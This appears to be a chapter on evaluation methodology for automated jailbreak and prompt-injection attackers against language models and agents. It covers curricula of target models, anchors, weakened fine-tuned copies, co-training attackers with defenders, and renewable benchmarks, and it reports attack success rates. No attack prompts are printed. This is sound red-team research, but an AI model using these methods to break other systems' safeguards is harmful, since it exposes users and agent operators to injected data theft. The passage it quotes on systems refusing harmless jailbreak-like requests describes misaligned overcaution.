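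The formula is the same for estimating $\theta$ when $\beta$ is known. Testers should therefore aim for a success rate of about half, by choosing suitable attacks when they want to rank targets and suitable targets when they want to rank attack methods. For ranking targets, Stanford AIMS Lab recommends adaptive testing, in which a program estimates the target's robustness after each reply and picks the attack whose difficulty is closest to that estimate. According to the chapter, this reduces the number of attempts by half to two thirds, but testers first have to calibrate the attacks by running all of them on a panel of reference models.

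All this assumes that one number describes an attack's strength on every target. That assumption failed for the AutoRISE prompt sets, where which set was better depended mostly on the target. The theory is still a good guide to which targets give precise scores, but a precise score on one target may be of little use for predicting an attack's strength on another.

### Middling targets and what they leave out

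The curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted has the same form as the model above, with the capability gap in place of $\beta-\theta$. It can help find a target of middling difficulty. With the median slope and intercept, an attacker that scores 62% on MMLU-Pro should succeed on half its requests against a target that scores about 51%. This success rate is for the best of four methods with up to 25 attempts per request, so single attempts would succeed less often. Individual targets also deviate from the curve, so a short pilot is more reliable. With fifty attempts and a 50% success rate, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, which is small enough to rule out saturated targets.

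The same reasoning applies to requests, since a middling average can hide saturated ones. Pilot attempts on each request would show which ones are saturated. But if a tester makes ten attempts per request and drops every request with no successes, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 90% chance of being dropped. The final test would then leave out most of the requests that rarely succeed.

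A target that is too hard for comparing attacks can still be a good one for developing them. A 50% success rate is best for measuring a method, but a search can work with a much lower rate. PISmith learned well from a starting rate of 1.9%, and there is more room to improve when successes are rare.

The main drawback of middling targets is that they may not be the systems anyone needs to assess. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent. The two attackers made similar progress on the easy scenarios, so a test with only those would have shown little difference between them. On the hard scenarios, GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

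### The target-sequence experiment

Yin and colleagues tested whether a search can start on easier targets and work up to one it could never have learned from directly. Their attacker was a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. The tasks came from AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 prompt-injection cases covering GitHub, shopping and daily life. They trained the attacker only on the 180 GitHub cases and tested it on all 560, with ten attempts per case. They used PISmith for training except in one comparison, which used RL-Hammer.

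| Training targets, in order | Tested on | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 0% |
| Luna and an undefended Llama together (RL-Hammer) | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra only | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0% | 0% |
| Terra and an undefended Llama together (RL-Hammer) | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0% | 0% |
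| GPT-5-nano, Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Every multi-stage sequence in the table runs from weaker to stronger targets, so the order alone can't explain the results. The step from GPT-5-nano to Terra seems to have been too large. With GPT-4o-mini, the problem may have been what the attacker learned. In the one example case that Yin and colleagues compare, the attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini had learned a blunt approach that openly contradicts the user, which robust models are trained to reject. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano was less confrontational, and the later stages refined its approach. One case is weak evidence, though, and the paper doesn't report either attacker's starting success rate on Luna.

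Their pre-stage test determines the next target. After each stage, the tester freezes the attacker and runs it on the training cases against the candidate targets. The next stage uses the most robust candidate against which the attacker has any success, or the final target as soon as the attacker has any success against it. Training needs a minimum share of informative groups, but a non-zero success rate is easier to check. The two frozen attackers described earlier were the candidates for the Terra stage. The one that never succeeded had trained only on GPT-5-nano, and the one with the 1.9% success rate had then also trained on Luna.

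A non-zero success rate is a lenient standard. One success in 1,800 attempts would meet it, but at that rate, running all 180 cases in groups of eight would produce, on average, less than one group to learn from. An attacker that starts with a rate of zero may still learn. The attacker that went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra finished with an ASR@1 of 1.2% on the GitHub cases and had broken four of the 180. The successful Terra stage started not far ahead, at 1.9% and 11 cases, so the failed run might have succeeded with more training. A longer GPT-5-nano stage would have been a useful control for the extra training stage in the longer sequence, although more training on a target the attacker already beats would probably not have closed a gap of this size.

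The final attacker also worked on models it had never trained against. Of the six that Yin and colleagues tried first, Gemini-3.6-flash was the most robust, with an ASR@10 of 21.8%, and DeepSeek-v4-flash was the least robust, with 95.4%. The untrained attacker never exceeded 0.2%. Further training against one of the six, Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, raised ASR@10 on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. It also raised the rate on the model's successor, Muse-Spark-1.3, from 22.0% to 73.9%, although the attacker had not trained against the successor. Against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family, the Terra attacker reached an ASR@10 of 7.3%. That passes the pre-stage test, but Yin and colleagues could not afford to train against Sol.

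### How moving targets break comparisons

In the Rasch model, success depends only on the difference between strength and robustness. If every attack gains 2 units of strength and every target gains 2 units of robustness, all success rates stay the same. A flat success rate during a search could therefore mean that nothing changed or that attacker and target improved equally. Changing the target can also make an unchanged attacker look much weaker. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker on Luna, where it succeeded on 75.7% of its attempts at the GitHub cases. When they moved the same frozen attacker to Terra, it succeeded on 1.9%.

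An anchor target fixes the scale because it never changes and every new attacker faces it with the same requests, settings and judge. Suppose an old attacker scored 30% on the anchor, and a new one scores 60% on the anchor and 20% on a new target. The log-odds on the anchor rose from −0.85 to 0.41, so the new attacker is stronger by 1.25. Without the anchor, the change from 30% to 20% would look like a decline. Subtracting 1.25 from the new attacker's log-odds on the new target, −1.39, gives −2.64, which means the old attacker would have scored about 7% there.

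The prediction will be wrong if the new attacker's advantage is specific to certain targets, as it often is. On the GitHub cases, the final training stage on Terra raised the attacker's log-odds by 0.27 on Luna and by 3.06 on Terra. If the old attacker is still available, running it on the new target would test the prediction.

### Weakened copies of the target

In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) made easier targets from the target itself by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. They used one, two or three passes through the data to produce three copies with progressively weaker safeguards. The attacker trained against the weakest copy first and the strongest last, with a third of about 5,000 attack goals for each.

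Rewards rose steadily when Guo and colleagues trained their attacker against weakened copies of the target, but were sparse and did not rise steadily when they trained it against the original. This shows that weakened copies supply a selection signal, but not how much the attacker learned, because rewards are easier to earn against a weaker target and they report the comparison only as a curve of training rewards. The finished attacker averaged a 65.2% success rate on eight models, compared with 52.3% for the best earlier method, but it had also been trained on examples of existing attacks and on writing varied ones, so the gain can't be credited to the weakened copies alone.

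A weakened copy keeps most of the original's knowledge and behavior, so attacks on it may carry over to the original better than attacks on an unrelated weak model. If the copy is so weak that it answers unmodified harmful requests, the attacker earns rewards for attacks that add nothing to the request, so each copy needs its own direct-request baseline. Fine-tuning requires more access than most testers have to closed models, and the simpler alternative of loosening a chatbot's instructions did not help in ACEA.

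Scores on the copies are not comparable with scores on the original. But a tester can store the copies and reuse them for years, which would make them good anchors.

### Training attacker and defender together

GPT-Red's training adjusts its difficulty automatically. In each round, the program draws a task and one of several defending models, runs the attacker against that defender, and then updates both models. Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped during training when a defender learned to resist its current approach, and recovered when the attacker found another. The success rate is a poor measure of the attacker's progress because the defenders are improving too.

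They therefore tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender from throughout the run. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every defender, old or new. Without the saved defenders as anchors, the run could have been mistaken for two models cycling without improving. When only the attacker learned, it improved mainly against the defender it trained on and did worse against others.

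Using several defenders at once also matters, because attackers facing a single defender often settled on one narrow class of attack. In another run, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, and the attacks it found for one did not always work on the other eight.

To compare OpenAI's models over time, Wallace and colleagues instead used GPT-Red as a fixed attacker. Its success rate fell with each model from GPT-5.3 on, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. The scores are comparable because the attacker is the same, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and may have learned to resist that attacker in particular. Attacks written by people in a 2025 competition are a partial check on this. The only one counted as a success against GPT-5.6 was an error by the judge. Success rates on that set are now at the floor for OpenAI's models, so it can't be used to tell whether the next model is more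 resistant.

### Dropping the cases already solved

A search can also get harder as it drops the targets it has already breached. *MobileJailBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a simulated phone. An automatic check compares the phone's state before and after each task. Once the check confirms a breach, the search drops that task and directs all further attempts to the unsolved ones. The forbidden outcome and the check stay fixed, so a late success means the same as an early one.

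Across ten models, the share of tasks breached rose from an average of 69.6% after two plain attempts to 85.9% after the search. Some of that rise may come from the extra attempts alone. The published percentages fit a set of 140 tasks, which makes it possible to work out how the search did on the tasks that remained:

| Target | Breached before search | Breached after search | Remaining tasks breached |
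|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 89.3% | 98.6% | 13 of 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 83.6% | 46 of 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4% | 70.0% | 19 of 61 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 63.6% | 5 of 56 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro looked like the most robust of the ten models in the plain attempts, but three others had lower breach rates after the search. The share of remaining tasks breached shows what the search added, but it isn't comparable between models because each has a different set of tasks left. The cumulative share is safer to compare because it covers the same tasks for every model.

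New tasks enter the benchmark only with a new version, whose task set is then frozen. Since the old tasks stay in, a tester can score them separately and compare models across versions. Overall scores are not directly comparable across versions because, in Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, a new mix of requests changes the quantity that the success rate estimates. The first expansion added 50 tasks built from observed weaknesses. On the first run, Qwen3.5-122B failed 96% of them, and the other nine models failed between 36% and 82%. If those weaknesses were observed mainly in Qwen, as the paper seems to imply, its 96% failure rate overstates how far it trails the others.

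### Writing new attacks when the old ones stop working

Searches for defences reach the floor too. In *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent rewrote the software around an AI agent to make it resist prompt injections while still doing its job. The AI agent used GPT-4o-mini and was tested on a fixed set of 560 attacks. The best version reduced successful attacks from 282 to 17. At that point, a fixed set has few failures left for the search to learn from.

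Their remedy was a second search that writes new attacks. It uses only cases in which the defence had stayed secure and the agent had finished the user's task. It keeps an attack only if the attack succeeds and the agent still finishes the task, which excludes attacks that merely break the agent. The search produced 82 attacks, and the defence search then continued with both the original and new attacks.

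Wang, Liu and colleagues compared this with a search that continued from the same point with the same budget but without the new attacks. Among defences at least as useful as their chosen one, the best from the search with new attacks allowed 17 successful attacks, and the best from the other search allowed 146. This comparison is biased towards the search with new attacks, because that search produced the chosen defence, which set the standard for usefulness. A fairer comparison counts the acceptably useful defences that allowed at most 32 successful attacks. The search with new attacks found four and the other found one, which still favours adding new attacks, but much less strongly.

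The new attacks moved scores off the floor. When Wang, Liu and colleagues put a different model, Qwen3.5-35B, inside one of the evolved defences, 5 of the 560 original attacks succeeded (0.9%) and 15 of the 82 new ones did (18%). The two percentages are not comparable. Every defence faced the same 560 original attacks, so that score can still be used for comparisons over time. The new set is biased against the defences that the attack search used for practice, and the researchers explicitly do not treat it as held-out.

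### Renewable benchmarks

JBDistill-Bench, the strongest older prompt set in the AutoRISE comparison, comes from a procedure for rebuilding a benchmark when it wears out. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, ran four published attack methods on 200 HarmBench requests against four small open-weight models. From the resulting pool they selected 500 prompts, which they tested on ten other models. They tried several ways of selecting and counted how many of the 45 possible pairs of models each set could separate, meaning that the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap:

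| Prompts selected | Average success rate | Pairs of models separated |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 39 of 45 |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 38 of 45 |
| Best prompts overall | 81.8% | 32 of 45 |

The most successful prompts distinguished between the fewest models, as the information formula predicts for a set close to its ceiling. A developer looking for as many failures as possible might still prefer these prompts.

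Prompts chosen for their success on certain models could be unfair to other models from the same family. To check, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without the Llama models and again without the Gemma models. Success rates on four related models fell by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. But three of those rates were above 90% and the fourth was 7%, and at those levels even a real bias would move the score by only a few points. On the fourth model, the drop from 7.0% to 5.6% was a fifth of all successes.

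Rebuilding the benchmark without any of the original prompts changed the order of only four of the 45 pairs among the ten models. That is good evidence that two editions rank models alike, but it doesn't make their success rates comparable. If a new edition used stronger attacks, every model's rate would rise, and a reader could mistake that for a decline in safety. Running both editions on the same few models would show how the two sets of rates compare.

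Old prompts can also serve as anchors, but they become less useful over time because developers can train new models to resist published attacks. A frozen target doesn't change, but attackers can still be tuned to beat it, so testers should keep anchors out of the search.

### Choosing targets after seeing the results

Each of these approaches leaves the tester with choices, and making them after seeing the results can bias the comparison. Suppose a tester tries two equally good methods on ten targets, with 200 attempts per method on each target. At success rates near 50%, the measured difference on each target has a standard error of 5 percentage points. By chance alone, the favoured method's largest lead across the ten targets will average 7.7 points. A tester who reports only the target with that lead, perhaps calling it the most informative, will make the favoured method look better than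 the other.

A more innocent version is to drop targets that look too easy because the older method scored well on them. Some of those scores were high by luck, so the remaining targets will make the older method look worse than it is.

It is safer to choose the targets in a pilot, using a third method outside the comparison, and to make fresh attempts for the final scores. The tester can still drop saturated targets under a rule fixed in advance, such as a pilot success rate below 2% or above 98%. The dropped targets belong in the write-up because excluding them from the average makes the difference between methods larger.

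### A worked design

Suppose a company wants to know whether search method B is better than method A, and whether either threatens its new agent. The tester collects about ten candidate targets from several developers and makes 300 attempts on each with an older reference method, using requests set aside for the pilot. If the method's true success rate on a target is 1%, 300 attempts will nearly always produce at least one success.

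The tester picks three development targets from the results. The reference method succeeds 60% to 80% of the time on the weak target, 20% to 50% on the middle one and 0.5% to 5% on the strong one. The weak target should refuse most direct requests, so that successes against it come from the attacks. It also serves as a positive control. The tester uses two open-weight models as anchors, one easier and one harder, and stores their weights along with the judge, the requests and the settings. The tester holds out the company's agent and two other models, preferably from developers that supplied none of the development targets.

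Each method runs five separate searches on the same query budget. Every search starts on the weak target. At fixed intervals, the tester freezes the attacker and makes 300 attempts against the next target up. The search moves to that target once attempts on three different requests have succeeded, so a single misjudged reply can't trigger the move. These checks count towards the budget. A method that moves up sooner gets more time on the harder target, which is a fair advantage.

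At the end, each method makes 400 attempts on each target, spread over its five searches, on requests that no search has used. The tester also sends 400 direct requests to each target. These results are invented:

| Target | Role | Direct requests | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Development | 12% | 94% | 96% |
| Middle | Development | 3% | 48% | 61% |
| Strong | Development | 0% | 2% | 7% |
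| Easier anchor | Anchor | 5% | 70% | 81% |
| Harder anchor | Anchor | 1% | 15% | 24% |
| Model X | Held-out | 2% | 35% | 46% |
| Model Y | Held-out | 1% | 22% | 20% |
| Company's agent | Held-out | 0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Method B is clearly ahead on the middle target, both anchors and Model X, even allowing for some variation between searches. Scores on the weak target are too close to the ceiling to help much in comparing the methods. The methods are level on Model Y, so B's advantage doesn't hold on every target, and an average over all eight would hide this.

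On the company's agent, A succeeded twice and B six times in 400 attempts, a difference that chance could easily produce. On the anchors, B's log-odds of success are about 0.6 higher than A's. If that difference held on the agent and A's real rate were 0.5%, B's would be about 0.9%, and confirming the gap would take around 6,800 attempts per method. The company may not need to confirm it. Both methods recorded successes against its agent, so it should first read those eight replies to check whether the successes were real.

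The column of direct requests matters as much as the other two. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) likewise treats safety without an attack and resistance under attack as related but separate properties. Its measure is the share of non-violating replies to plain requests minus the share under attack. It also warns that some developers may train a system to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless. A tester can catch this by applying the same attacks to some harmless requests and reporting the refusals.

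When the study is repeated the following year, scores on the easier anchor may be close to the ceiling. The tester should add a harder anchor before that happens and run the same attackers on the old and new anchors while scores on both are still middling, so that later results stay on the same scale. The held-out models need replacing sooner, because a held-out model becomes a development target once someone changes a method in response to its score on that model.
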